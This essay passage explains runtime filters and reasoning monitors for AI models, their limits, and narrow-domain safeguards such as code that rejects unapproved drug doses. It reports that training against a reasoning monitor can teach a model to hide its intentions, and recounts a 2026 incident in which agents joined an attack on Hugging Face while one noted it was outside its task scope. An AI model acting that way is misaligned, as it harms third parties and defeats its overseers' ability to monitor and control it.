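Once a model is in use, developers add filters that inspect prompts, outputs and actions, and monitors that read its written reasoning. These are runtime monitors, but most are themselves learned, so they lack the separate, simpler assurance that makes the Simplex architecture convincing. Großmann cites a proof that some models can accept harmful prompts that no efficient filter could tell from harmless ones. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary filters fail. In practice, monitoring a model's written reasoning helps to detect misbehaviour,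 but training the model against the monitor can teach it to hide its intentions.

Großmann also recounts a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. The written reasoning gave investigators useful evidence afterwards but did not stop the attack.

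Unlike the landing aid or the eye disease detector, a general-purpose model also has no declared operational domain. Daedalean could list the weather and runways its tests covered, but people may ask a chatbot about anything. A company that uses a language model for one narrow task can restore some of those limits. For instance, a hospital might let a model suggest drug doses but have ordinary code reject any dose outside the range pharmacists have approved for that patient. Engineers could verify that code completely. It would keep every dose within the approved range, but it couldn't detect a wrong choice of drug.
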